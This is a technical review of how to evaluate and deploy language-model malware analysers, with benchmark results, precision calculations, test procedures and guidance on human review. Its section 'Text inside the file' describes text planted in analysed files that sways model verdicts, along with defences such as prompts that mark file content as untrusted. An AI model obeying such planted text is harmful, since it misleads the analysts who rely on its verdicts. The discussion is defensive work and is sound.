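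A model's verdicts can improve without better evidence behind them. When Zheng and colleagues added each app's package name, version, declared components and signing details to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared 83.3% of the benign apps, up from 47.8%, and Claude cleared all of them, up from 88%. The evidence scores changed little or got worse. The models apparently relied more on the app's identity, which is useful but can't replace an account of what the code does.

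Invented functions and addresses are the easiest faults to remove, because software can look them up. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues describe a step that extracts every network address, file hash and technique number from a finished report and labels it verified, valid but unverified, or invalid. A correctly formed address would be labelled valid but unverified until something confirms it. The lookup should search the file itself rather than the analysis log, since one model in G DATA's trial reported the website of its own analysis tool as suspicious.

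### Five ways a report fails

Zheng and colleagues read the 350 reports that the study's seven models wrote on 50 malicious apps, and classified each faulty report by the first step where its reasoning went wrong.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the decisive evidence | 34.5% | The report on a banking trojan described encryption and a hidden download but not the phishing pages or the theft of financial data. |
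| Misreading the evidence | 3.7% | An app with a fake Instagram login sent passwords to an attacker. The model saw ordinary web and advertising components and answered "benign". |
| Failing to connect the evidence | 23.6% | The model found password theft and the monitoring of notifications, but not that the app used both to break into accounts at a financial exchange. |
| Choosing the wrong category | 35.6% | The model recovered most of a rootkit's behaviour but gave little weight to its exploit and answered "trojan". |
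| Claiming more than the code supports | 2.6% | In a benign app, the model described Android's standard scheduler for background work as a channel for an attacker's commands. |

The published shares exactly match 120, 13, 82, 124 and 9 reports out of 348. If Zheng and colleagues calculated them that way, they found a fault in all but two of the 350 reports. Some of these faults are mild, such as a wrong category in an otherwise sound report.

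A reviewer can find misread evidence and unsupported claims by comparing the report with the code it cites, but these faults make up about 6% of the failures. More than a third of the reports failed because they did not mention the decisive code. Checking the citations cannot reveal this, so the reviewer also needs to know what code the model did not examine.

Unsupported claims are probably rare in this table because nearly all the apps were malicious. They would matter more in ordinary use, where most files are benign. The benchmark has only 25 benign apps, so each one changes the clearance rate by four percentage points. This makes it weak evidence of how often models report malicious behavior that isn't there.

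The reference reports are also limited because the experts mostly wrote about malware families, so one report may serve several apps and describe a behaviour that a particular variant lacks. A model that correctly leaves it out then loses points. Three language models judged relevance, and each came from a developer that also had a model under test. Zheng and colleagues checked the judges' scores for overall report quality by hand on 350 reports and disagreed with eight, but they do not report a similar check for the relevance scores.

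### Deleting the cited code

A deletion test checks whether a verdict depends on the evidence given for it. The tester removes the code the model treated as important and measures what changes. If nothing changes, the model may have relied on something else.

MalEval tests a model's ranking of functions by removing the 10% of summaries that the model rated most sensitive, replacing them with summaries that had ranked too low to be included, and having the model write a new report. Claude's evidence score fell by 12.3 points, from 30.0% to 17.6%, and Gemini's fell by 11.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by only 1.4 points, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as reliance on prior expectations rather than on the code. However, Llama started at only 6.9%, and because it had chosen the "sensitive" functions itself, a poor ranking would also produce a small drop.

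In *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*, Wang, Topolovec and colleagues gave five open-weight models 196 malicious and 200 benign PowerShell scripts. Each model gave a verdict and marked the lines it judged responsible for any malicious behaviour. To measure the effect of removing those lines, the researchers deleted them from the malicious scripts and submitted what remained of them to VirusTotal. On average, 40.3% of VirusTotal's scanners had flagged the original scripts.

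| Model | Lines deleted | Fall in share of scanners flagging, in points | Scripts that no scanner flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.4% | 27.6 | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 26.2 | 13.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 20.8% | 25.8 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 15.8% | 25.0 | 15.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.9% | 23.3 | 15.1% |

The models had clearly found code that affects the scanners' verdicts. Llama's selections were the most precise, since deleting them had almost the same effect as deleting GPT-OSS's, which were twice as long. When the researchers asked for high-confidence lines only, Llama marked 7.3% of the code, and deleting it still lowered the share by 23.5 points. But most scripts were still flagged by at least one scanner. Even with GPT-OSS, which marked the most code, only about a quarter of the scripts passed every scanner after the deletions.

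The result depends on what the scanners look for. Some of them probably match fixed patterns, so deleting a recognisable line may stop them from flagging the program whether or not that line is harmful. The study lacks a useful control, which would be to delete the same number of randomly chosen lines. Its strongest result is the comparison between models, since all of them were tested with the same scanners.

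The explanations were less informative than the deletions. All five models' explanations were 82.5% to 84.4% similar to VirusTotal's descriptions, although Gemma wrongly flagged 28.1% of the benign scripts and Mixtral only 1.5%. All five judged the same four malicious scripts benign. Some of these only listed user accounts or network settings, changed file dates or took screenshots, which administrators also do.

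A reviewer can test the evidence behind a verdict on any compiled program by leaving the cited functions out of the prompt and asking the model again. If the verdict stays "malicious", either the program contains more harmful code or the model based its verdict on something it did not report. The reviewer can ask the model to cite its remaining evidence, then repeat the test. Each round requires another model call.

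### Letting fixed rules give the verdict

Another approach takes the verdict away from the model. In *MARS* (October 2026), the model reads evidence about a program and lists separate claims, such as "the program can install a service that starts with Windows". It gives each claim a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula computes the verdict:

score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity factor)

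Suspicious use of system functions has a weight of 2.2, signs of persistence (attempts to survive a restart) 2.0, network indicators 1.0 and signs of legitimacy −1.5. Each weight is multiplied by a factor that rises with severity from 0.55 to 1.5. For example, a program with a suspicious function at severity 4, a persistence claim at severity 3 and a trusted signature at severity 3 scores 2.2 × 1.25 + 2.0 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.25. Choi tuned the score thresholds for each model on 197 separate files. A score of 3.25 means "suspicious" with the thresholds for Qwen3.5-397B and "benign" with those for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

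Choi compared this method with asking the same model directly for a verdict, using identical evidence on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The evidence included file headers, imported functions, readable strings and signatures, but no pseudo-C. A "suspicious" label counted as an alarm. The costs are estimates per 1,000 files at assumed token prices.

| Model | Accuracy, direct verdict | Accuracy, scored claims | Cost, direct | Cost, claims |
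|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | $6.06 | $5.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | $3.43 | $4.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | $3.39 | $4.78 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | $3.50 | $4.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | $3.70 | $5.22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | $3.22 | $4.50 |

Direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 points, and cheaper for five of them. They were still more accurate when Choi used the test labels to pick the best possible limit for each model, so badly chosen limits don't explain the gap. The models probably use information that their claims leave out, such as a familiar product name, or combine weak signs in ways that a simple sum cannot. A seventh model, Gemma3-27B, did 16.3 points better with claims because its direct verdicts flagged many benign files. Choi left it out of the main comparison because its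 provider had withdrawn it.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the models understood the programs. A small conventional classifier given only the processor type, file size, randomness of the bytes, and whether the file was packed or signed reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on malicious and benign files) of 93.6% on the Windows files. The direct verdicts averaged 92.4%. The malicious files were mostly 32-bit and the benign ones mostly 64-bit, so a system could do well without examining behaviour. On the 300 files that were hardest for this classifier, direct verdicts still beat scored claims for every model.

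Scoring claims with fixed rules does not make the whole system repeatable, because the model lists different claims each time. Choi ran three models ten times on 59 files. With direct verdicts, between 70% and 100% of the files kept the same alarm status in all ten runs, depending on the model and platform. With scored claims, the range was 63% to 97%. Missing evidence also affected scored claims more. Without the indicators that Choi's separate rule-based detector looks for, recall fell by 29.2 points for scored claims and 10.0 for direct verdicts.

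Scored claims let a reviewer see how each one affected the verdict. A team can also change a weight and recompute old verdicts without another model call. Choi reproduced all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including those of two models that the provider had since withdrawn. Applying the deployed system's different rules to the same records gave the same label in only 49.5% of cases, so the verdict depends heavily on the weights, which Choi chose by hand. Nobody checked whether the claims were true. An optional second pass had the same model mark each claim as supported, hypothetical or unsupported, but the tested formula ignored these marks.

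A sensible compromise is to ask the model for a direct verdict and store a list of claims with it. If the claims contradict the verdict, the file can go to an analyst. Choi did not test this combination.

### A reviewer that can reject findings

Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Malaika*, keep the verdict with the model but limit what can reach the final report. Their system for Android apps, published in July 2026 by largely the same group as MalEval, works in stages:

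1. Conventional analysis selects functions that use sensitive permissions or contain suspicious strings.
2. For each of these functions, an agent called the Explorer proposes an explanation. It can request summaries of functions and classes and a list of callers.
3. Once it has found a concrete behaviour, the Explorer can search the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue for a matching technique.
4. A second agent, the Reviewer, checks whether the code supports the explanation and sends it back if not.
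5. A final agent writes the report using only the findings that the Reviewer accepted.

Microsoft's Project Ire similarly checks a report with its validator, but Malaika's Reviewer acts on each finding before the report exists.

On the MalEval apps, Malaika with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 cleared 24 of the 25 benign apps and confirmed 93.1% of the malicious ones. Its F1 score for categories was 45.7%, against 27.0% for MalEval's own procedure, though it still misjudged every rootkit. Qian and colleagues do not report the triplet score, so it is unclear whether the evidence itself improved.

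A smaller test on 20 apps compared Malaika with the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex by counting the ATT&CK techniques each system attributed to the malware. The counts are totals over all the apps, averaged over three runs.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika | 75 | 37 | 67.6% | 24.6% | $0.33 |
| Malaika without the Reviewer | 78 | 40 | 65.0% | 25.6% | $0.17 |
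| Malaika without its code analysis tools | 42 | 121 | 27.9% | 13.2% | $0.12 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 | 59.0% | 51.3% | $1.54 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 56 | 41 | 56.2% | 18.8% | $0.96 |

Malaika made a third as many wrong attributions as Claude Code and cost about a fifth as much, but it also made fewer than half as many correct attributions. A team that wants a short list it can trust would prefer Malaika, while an analyst who intends to check everything would get more from Claude Code.

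The Reviewer doubled the cost but made little difference to the results. Removing it added about three wrong attributions and three correct ones, which is within the variation between runs. Without the code analysis tools, wrong attributions more than tripled. Removing catalogue search had a similar effect, with 97 wrong attributions when the system had to rely on the model's memory. Giving the first agent better tools for checking its claims seems to help more than asking a second agent whether those claims are well supported.

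Qian and colleagues examined in detail a spyware sample from the GolfSpy family that poses as a prayer app. Malaika and Claude Code each found eight correct techniques, but Claude Code also reported nine that counted as wrong, and Malaika reported three. Most of the wrong ones were based on real code. Claude Code described lightly scrambled text as an encrypted channel, and a request for access to messages and contacts as an attempt to gain administrator rights. Malaika inferred from a permission to draw over other apps that the spyware captured what users typed, although no code did so.

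Three of Claude Code's nine errors and one of Malaika's three were correct descriptions of the app, counted as wrong because the reference list for its family lacked them. Counting them as correct raises Claude Code's precision to 11 of 17 and Malaika's to 9 of 11. Scoring against the reference lists therefore understates the precision of both systems, and probably that of the others in the table.

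In these errors, the function exists and the quoted line is real, but the line supports a weaker claim than the report makes. A permission shows what an app may do and an imported function shows what a program could do, but neither shows that the program does it. A reviewer should accept "captures keystrokes" only if the report cites the code that receives the keystrokes and the code that stores or sends them.

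### Text inside the file

Text inside a file can sway a model's verdict, and some models are much more susceptible than others. The first defence is to treat everything from the file as data. Choi's prompts mark strings, commands and decompiled code as untrusted, tell the model not to follow any instructions in them, and replace most file names with neutral labels. Wang and colleagues removed all comments from the scripts, so the models had to judge the commands themselves. These measures reduce the text's influence but don't eliminate it.

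The system should also limit how much text from one file can enter a prompt. In Choi's tests, no model gave a usable answer for eleven malicious files, because the evidence collector did not limit the length of individual strings and produced between 2.9 and 25.2 MB of evidence for each file.

The more important rule is to require code evidence for claims that lower suspicion, because these help an attacker most. Examples are claims that the file comes from a known company, belongs to a familiar product or runs a command for an innocent reason. A name or description in the file does not establish any of these. A tool outside the model should verify the file's digital signature, and the report should trace the command to its source. This rule would have exposed the error in BinaryAudit's DHCP case, in which the agent mistook a backdoor for the program's normal script handling. In a system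 that scores claims, a sign of legitimacy should reduce the score only after such a check.

### A checklist for accepting a report

The first two checks need only software. The others need an analyst or, for some of them, a separate model that is given the code and the claim but not the verdict.

1. Look up every function, address and quoted string in the file, and reject a report that cites something absent.
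2. Search the file for every network address, file name and hash in the report. If the program stores one in encrypted form, ask for a script that decodes it and run the script.
3. Read the code cited for each claim that the verdict depends on, and reword any claim that goes further than the code. "Could record the screen" and "records the screen" need different evidence.
4. Where a claim joins several functions, follow the data from one to the next. For theft, the report should cite the code that collects the data, the code that sends it and the connection between them.
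5. Look for evidence that rules out an ordinary program with the same code. If there is none, the verdict should be "undecided".
6. For a "benign" verdict, check which functions the model opened and what it could not read, such as packed code or an encrypted list. Every reassuring claim needs code or a tool's result behind it.
7. Remove the cited code from the prompt and ask again. If the verdict does not change, ask for the remaining evidence.
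8. Repeat the analysis at least once and compare the claims as well as the verdicts. Two runs that agree on "malicious" for unrelated reasons need a closer look.
9. Store the report with the claims, the cited code, the model's name and version, and the instructions, so that someone can later find out where a wrong verdict began.

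## Estimating errors in use and deciding what a verdict may trigger

A careful reviewer can determine whether one report is sound, but before a team lets verdicts trigger any action, it also needs to know how many will be wrong across thousands of files. Published precision figures seldom provide this number, because precision depends on how common malware is where the system runs.

### From test results to precision in use

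Suppose a system examines N files with a base rate of b, so N × b of them are malicious. It flags a share r of these (its recall) and a share f of the N × (1 − b) benign files (its false positive rate). Precision is the malicious part of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The same relation is simpler in odds, the number of malicious files for each benign one:

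odds among flagged files = odds among all files × r / f

The odds of malware among all files depend on the stream, but the factor by which a flag multiplies them, r / f, describes the system. When Microsoft tested Project Ire on files that its other tools had left undecided, recall was 0.26 and the false positive rate 0.04, so a flag multiplied the odds by 6.5. Microsoft did not publish the base rate, but we can calculate it from the precision of 0.89, which means 8.1 malicious files for each benign one among the flagged files. Dividing by 6.5 gives odds of 1.24 among all the files, or a base rate of about 55%. Because Microsoft rounded its figures, the true value could lie between 50% and 60%.

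If 1% of 10,000 files were malicious, Ire would, at the same rates, flag 26 of the 100 malicious files and 396 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its precision would be 26 of 422, or about 6%.

In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk about finding security flaws with AI, Dolan-Gavitt illustrates this problem with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so only about 1% of those who test positive are ill.

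The table applies the formula to four results given earlier, assuming that recall and the false positive rate do not change with the base rate.

| System and test | r / f | Precision at 50% malicious | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Ire, Windows drivers | 41.5 | 98% | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, sandbox reports | 10.9 | 92% | 55% | 10% | 1% |
| Project Ire, undecided files | 6.5 | 87% | 42% | 6% | 0.6% |
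| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned, pseudo-C | 3.9 | 80% | 30% | 4% | 0.4% |

Low base rates are common. Of the 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal first received on one day in October 2025, antivirus engines correctly flagged at most 34, about 0.3%. Filtering files with a cheap first check raises the base rate for the model that judges the rest, so these systems are better suited to a queue of suspicious files than to a raw feed.

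The weak point of such a forecast is its assumption that error rates stay constant. Ire's 4% came from unusually difficult files, and it would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary ones. MalTotal's false-alarm rate varied widely. On the Go, Java and PHP projects in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, it wrongly flagged 7 of 298 benign repositories, or 2.3%, a count calculated from their published precision and recall. At that rate, their run on 120,000 GitHub repositories would have produced about 2,800 false alarms, but it produced 502, or about 0.4%. The benchmark used popular repositories, which contain more code that can look suspicious.

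Even with that low rate, many of the 1,553 alarms were wrong. How many depends on how one classifies the 487 repositories that described themselves as security research. Reviewers confirmed 564 of the other 1,066 alarms, or 53%. Across all 1,553, the share of correct alarms is 36% if the 487 count as errors and 68% if they count as correct. A company that wants to keep attack tools off its computers would find an alarm on a penetration-testing kit useful, while a service that reports criminals to GitHub would not. A team has to decide how to classify such tools before it measures its error rate.

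A "benign" verdict needs the same calculation. The share of malware among the files that a system clears is:

share missed = b × (1 − r) / (b × (1 − r) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

For Ire's undecided files this comes to 49%, so about half of the files it cleared were malicious. If 1% of incoming files were malware, a "benign" verdict would lower the chance that a file is malicious only from 1% to 0.8%, which gives an analyst almost no reason to close a case.

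### What small tests cannot prove

A measured rate is an estimate, and with few files it is a rough one. The fine-tuned Gemini model of Chawla and Prasad wrongly flagged 6 of 28 benign files, or 21%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured share, n the number of files and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

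The tuned model wrongly flagged 6 of the 28 benign programs, which gives a confidence interval of 10% to 40% for its false alarm rate. If 1% of the programs it scans are malware, its precision could be from 2% to 8%. The untuned model wrongly flagged 4 of the 28, with an interval of 6% to 31%, so the test is too small to show whether tuning made false alarms more common.

Even a test with no false alarms leaves the false positive rate uncertain. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n benign files is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three, an approximation that puts the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. In Choi's test, GLM-5.2 caught 92.6% of the malicious Linux programs and flagged none of 300 benign ones. Its false positive rate could still be 1%. If it were, and 1% of files were malicious, more than half of its alarms would be false.

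Grabowski and colleagues expect practical malware detection to need a false positive rate below 0.001%, or one file in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 benign files with no false alarms, or about 474,000 with one. The model calls may be affordable, since GPT-5.6 Luna judged npm files for about $18 per 10,000, which would come to $540 for 300,000. Accurate labels are harder to get, because if even one of the 300,000 "benign" files is malware and the model catches it, the test appears to fail.

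Similar files also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A team that tests ten builds of the same installer learns little more than it would from one. Choi's 1,195 programs formed 1,001 groups of near-duplicates, and Choi calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole groups.

### Other ways a test can mislead

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine common flaws, such as inaccurate labels, test data the model had already seen and unnamed model versions. Every paper had at least one, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the flaws found. Several of the nine directly affect malware verdicts.

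The benign files in a test set can be too easy to classify. Given the same instructions for both sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 18.5% of Choi's benign Windows programs and 3.3% of the benign Linux ones. The Windows set contained installers, packed software and unsigned tools, while the Linux files all came from Debian packages. Neither set had many administrative tools or potentially unwanted programs, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. Benign and malicious files can also differ in ways unrelated to malice. In Choi's Windows set, a classifier given only the processor type reached a balanced accuracy of 86.9%.

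Labels based on antivirus votes change over time. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) describes a variant of a known Windows backdoor. On 28 May 2026, one of 72 products on VirusTotal flagged it. A week later, seven of 70 did, but several large vendors still missed it. Ire judged the file malicious from its code alone. A test that labelled files by majority vote would have counted this correct verdict as a false alarm on both dates.

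Published malware collections contain errors too. When three experts checked 7,787 npm packages that other sources had labelled malicious, Guo and colleagues removed 1,367 (18%) because fewer than two of the experts saw a recognisable malicious action. The experts read the code that GuardDog and another detector had flagged, which saved time. This may also have favoured those detectors when Guo and colleagues later tested them on the same packages, because the experts were more likely to overlook malicious code that neither detector had flagged.

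Test files may also have been in the model's training data. When Evertz and colleagues included a fifth of the test data in a model's fine-tuning data, its F1 score rose by 8 to 11 points. The effect of ordinary training data is harder to isolate. Zhao and colleagues compared malicious packages from before May 2024 with 260 from after January 2025, which neither of their two models could have seen in training. On Python packages, recall fell from 97.0% to 91.0% for GPT-4o and from 96.9% to 92.6% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's miss rate therefore tripled, though Zhao and colleagues call the differences slight. On JavaScript packages, DeepSeek-V3's recall rose by 3.6 points, so the packages' age and the models' familiarity with them don't explain all the differences in recall.

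Malware changes, and sometimes becomes simpler. In the npm study, a classifier trained on older packages caught 87% of malware from 2021 and 39% of malware from 2023. Attackers had moved to short, plain code that looked like ordinary packages, and the share of malware that used any evasion technique fell from 38% before 2021 to 22% in 2024 and 2025. GuardDog's detection rate recovered to 91% after its developers updated its rules. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards, though its knowledge base may have covered some of the test packages.

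Finally, the same system can give different answers on the same file. With direct verdicts, Choi's models chose the same label out of four in all ten runs for 63% to 93% of files. Their runs usually agreed more often on whether to raise an alarm than on whether a file was "suspicious" or "malicious". A rule that quarantines "malicious" files and only logs "suspicious" ones would therefore treat some files differently from one run to the next. In a related study, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three runs. A provider can also change the model behind an unchanged name, so a test needs to record the exact version and date.

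### A procedure for a local test

A team can avoid most of these problems by testing on its own files.

1. Decide what the verdict will trigger and what counts as malware, including remote administration tools, adware and security research tools.
2. Set the false positive rate the system must reach. For a target precision P, it is at most r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − P) / P. With a recall of 80%, a base rate of 1% and a target of 90%, the limit is 0.09%.
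3. Draw the benign files at random from the stream the system will serve. Add a separate set of difficult ones, such as drivers, installers, updaters and remote support tools, and report its results separately.
4. Use malware that first appeared after the model's training data ends, from many families, and keep one file from each group of near-duplicates.
5. Wait at least 30 days before labelling by antivirus results. Have two people judge the disputed files without seeing the model's verdicts, and keep those files in the test as a group of their own.
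6. Choose the prompt, model and thresholds on one set of files and measure the errors on another.
7. Run the system exactly as it will run in use, with the same time limits and spending caps. Count refusals, time-outs and oversized files as having no verdict.
8. Repeat at least a hundred files ten times to see how often the verdict changes.
9. Test a simple classifier on file size, processor type and signature as well. If it does nearly as well as the model, the test files are too easy to tell apart.
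10. Report the counts with their intervals, and calculate precision at the team's own base rate.

The next step is a trial in which the system judges live files but its verdicts trigger nothing. Analysts review every flagged file, so they can measure precision directly without estimating the base rate. This takes far fewer labels than showing that the false positive rate is tiny. If the first 75 flagged files in a representative sample are all malicious, precision is at least 96% with 95% confidence. The result holds only for that stream of files and that version of the system.

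Recall is harder to measure this way, because the missed files are hidden among the cleared ones. Suppose the system judges 50,000 files and flags 300, of which analysts confirm 120. The analysts also check 1,000 cleared files at random and find no malware. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 49,700 cleared files, or about 149, could be malicious, so recall could be anywhere from 45% to 100%.

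### Matching the action to the cost of an error

An action is worth taking when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If acting on a benign file costs C and acting on a malicious one prevents a loss of L, the chance that the file is malicious must be at least:

threshold = C / (C + L)

In a choice between two actions, C is the extra cost of the stronger one if the file is benign, and L is the extra loss it prevents if the file is malicious. The figures below are invented to show the calculation, so each team would have to substitute its own.

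| Action | Cost if benign | Loss prevented if malicious | Best choice when the chance of malware is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the verdict | $0 | $0 | below 1% |
| Send to an analyst | $30 | $3,000 | 1% to 19% |
| Quarantine on one computer | $500 | $5,000 | 19% to 96% |
| Block on every computer | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | above 96% |

Precision gives the chance that an average flagged file is malware. At Ire's 89% precision on undecided files, these costs would justify quarantining a flagged file but not blocking it everywhere. At 6% precision, the same system should only send files to analysts. Analysts' time then becomes the limit, since reviewing 422 alarms per 10,000 files at 20 minutes each would take 141 hours to find 26 malicious files.

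The chance of malware also varies between flagged files. A team can measure precision separately for groups such as unsigned files, files that a sandbox run has confirmed as harmful, or files that the model flagged in every run. The threshold for blocking a file should rise with the number of computers that have it, because wrongly blocking a file on one laptop can do little damage, whereas wrongly blocking a signed program installed on 10,000 computers could stop a business.

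A system that is allowed to answer "undecided" should do so when a wrong verdict in either direction would be worse than having an analyst review the file. A team can also add this answer by running the model several times and sending every file with a split result to an analyst. It then has to report how many files analysts receive, because a system that declines half of the files saves only half of the work.

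### When several opinions help

Repeated runs of one model remove random errors, and runs of different models might also remove some systematic ones. How much they can help depends on how often they fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for N voters that are each right with probability p and whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ:

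variance of the share of correct votes = p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of N independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p) / N. Correlation between votes increases this variance, so N votes with a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and adding more models never raises the total above two.

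Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or a base model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this on legal questions with several possible answers. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If a malware prompt allows only "malicious" and "benign", two models that are both wrong about a file must give the same wrong verdict.

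Choosing models for their differences reduces wrong answers, though often only a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared varied groups of models with equally capable groups on ten benchmarks, and the varied groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. This was mainly because the varied groups more often failed to reach a majority and gave no answer. When models judge malware, a file without a majority verdict can go to an analyst.

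The npm study allows a direct check on malware. The table compares GuardDog, which uses fixed rules, with IntelGuard, which uses a language model. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall of each detector and of their combinations.

| Error | GuardDog | IntelGuard | Both, if independent | Both, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign packages flagged, of 7,288 | 179 | 108 | 3 | 29 |
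| Malicious packages missed, of 6,420 | 647 | 397 | 40 | 166 |

The two detectors work very differently, yet they shared ten times as many false alarms and four times as many misses as expected by chance. Some packages, both benign and malicious, are hard to classify correctly by any method.

Multiplying the error rates of the checks in a tiered pipeline can overstate its precision. In the stream of 10,000 packages priced earlier, GuardDog passes 90 malicious and about 243 benign packages to the second check. IntelGuard wrongly flags 1.5% of benign packages overall. At that rate it would flag only 4 of the 243, and precision would be 96%. But it flagged 16% of the benign packages that GuardDog had flagged. At that rate it would flag about 39, and precision would be 69%. A second model's false positive rate therefore has to be measured on the files that the first check passes to it.

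How a team combines two verdicts should depend on the action they trigger. Requiring both to agree suits blocking, since it removes alarms that only one of them raises. Accepting either one suits analyst review, where missing malware is worse than reviewing a harmless program, but the second detector must add more true detections than false alarms. Adding Packj, which flags almost any package with sensitive calls, to GuardDog caught 665 more malicious packages but raised 6,015 more false alarms, and precision fell from 97% to 50%.

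Models can also check each other's claims instead of voting. In March 2026, SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* described a system for analyzing macOS malware in which four agents each use the output of a different tool (Radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja or IDA Pro). Fixed scripts extract everything a tool can report about the file, so an agent cannot overlook a function by failing to ask for it. The agents work one after another. Each receives the earlier findings and must mark every one AGREE or DISAGREE, with a reason for each rejection. In a second round they review the contested claims in a different order, and a final agent writes a report that gives a code address for every claim.

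The review caught several errors introduced by the tools. Radare2 had printed a server path as `/api/req_res`, but Ghidra showed that the file contained `/api/req/res`. The review also rejected a supposed "download" command that existed only in Binary Ninja's output, and a supposed hidden web address that was standard text from the Go language. In another file, only Ghidra's agent found some encrypted strings at first, and the other agents confirmed them when asked.

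SentinelOne accurately describes the result as a cumulative chain of evidence "rather than independent votes". All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and each saw what the others had concluded. The design can catch a mistake in one tool's output, because another tool reads the same bytes differently, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake in the models' shared idea of what malware looks like. Four agents that agree on "malicious" should therefore count as one opinion based on better-checked facts. SentinelOne gives no error rates, and its examples are all malware, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

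The most useful second opinion comes from a different kind of evidence, such as a sandbox run, a verified signature or a search for the same file on other computers. A team can test whether two checks make independent errors by comparing the share of files that both get wrong with the product of their error rates.

### Dividing the work between agent and analyst

*AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) describes two ways to divide the work between an AI agent and an analyst. In agent-led analysis, the agent plans the investigation, runs the tools and interprets the output. In analyst-led analysis, the analyst plans, and both run tools and interpret results. Either way, the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Zeltser, who created a widely used malware analysis toolkit, considers wrong conclusions especially likely in agent-led work.

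Much of the advice aims to keep the agent's opinion independent. Zeltser recommends hiding earlier reports from the agent because it may reuse their conclusions, as G DATA's models did with VirusTotal's results. Zeltser also advises describing the sample in neutral terms, since a prompt like "Explain how this trojan steals passwords" already assumes the sample is malicious. An analyst with a theory about some code should ask the agent for alternatives and a way to test each one. For a fresh opinion, the analyst should open a new session that contains only the findings the agent ought to consider.

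SentinelOne's agents, by contrast, share everything because their task is to test each other's claims. Both approaches are sound if the team keeps them separate. An agent that gives a second verdict should not see the first, while an agent that checks a claim needs to see the claim and the code but not the verdict.

The analyst also keeps control over steps with consequences outside the analysis. In Zeltser's scheme, the agent works in an isolated lab and asks for approval before it uploads a file, installs a tool or runs the sample. A limit on running time stops it from repeating a failing method for hours. Before anyone acts on a claim, for example by blocking a web address, the analyst decides what to verify personally and confirms each important claim by another method. One of Zeltser's questions is whether the evidence is a string, code capable of the behaviour, or an observation of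 the sample doing it. A block should rest on capable code or observed behaviour.

Analysts also need to watch for failed tools. SentinelOne's first scripts printed "Analysis complete" even when a tool had crashed, and the agent then produced nonsensical findings from an empty file. Zeltser advises checking that an agent does not report a failed or timed-out tool as having found nothing, a mistake that can lead to a benign verdict on a program the tool could not examine.

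Agents are best suited to tasks whose results are easy to test, such as decoding strings, searching large logs, and writing detection rules or a first draft of the report. The analyst still decides whether the user consented to a remote administration tool, because the analyst can ask the user.

### Automatic blocking and human review

The main argument for automatic blocking is speed. Ransomware can encrypt a computer long before an analyst opens the file. In the LOTUSLITE case, most antivirus products still missed the backdoor a week after Microsoft picked it up, and a system that acted on Ire's verdict could have protected computers in the meantime. Analysts also cannot read millions of files, and they make mistakes. Microsoft reports that analysts suffer from alert fatigue, and a reviewer who sees fifteen false alarms for every real one will probably start to dismiss them all.

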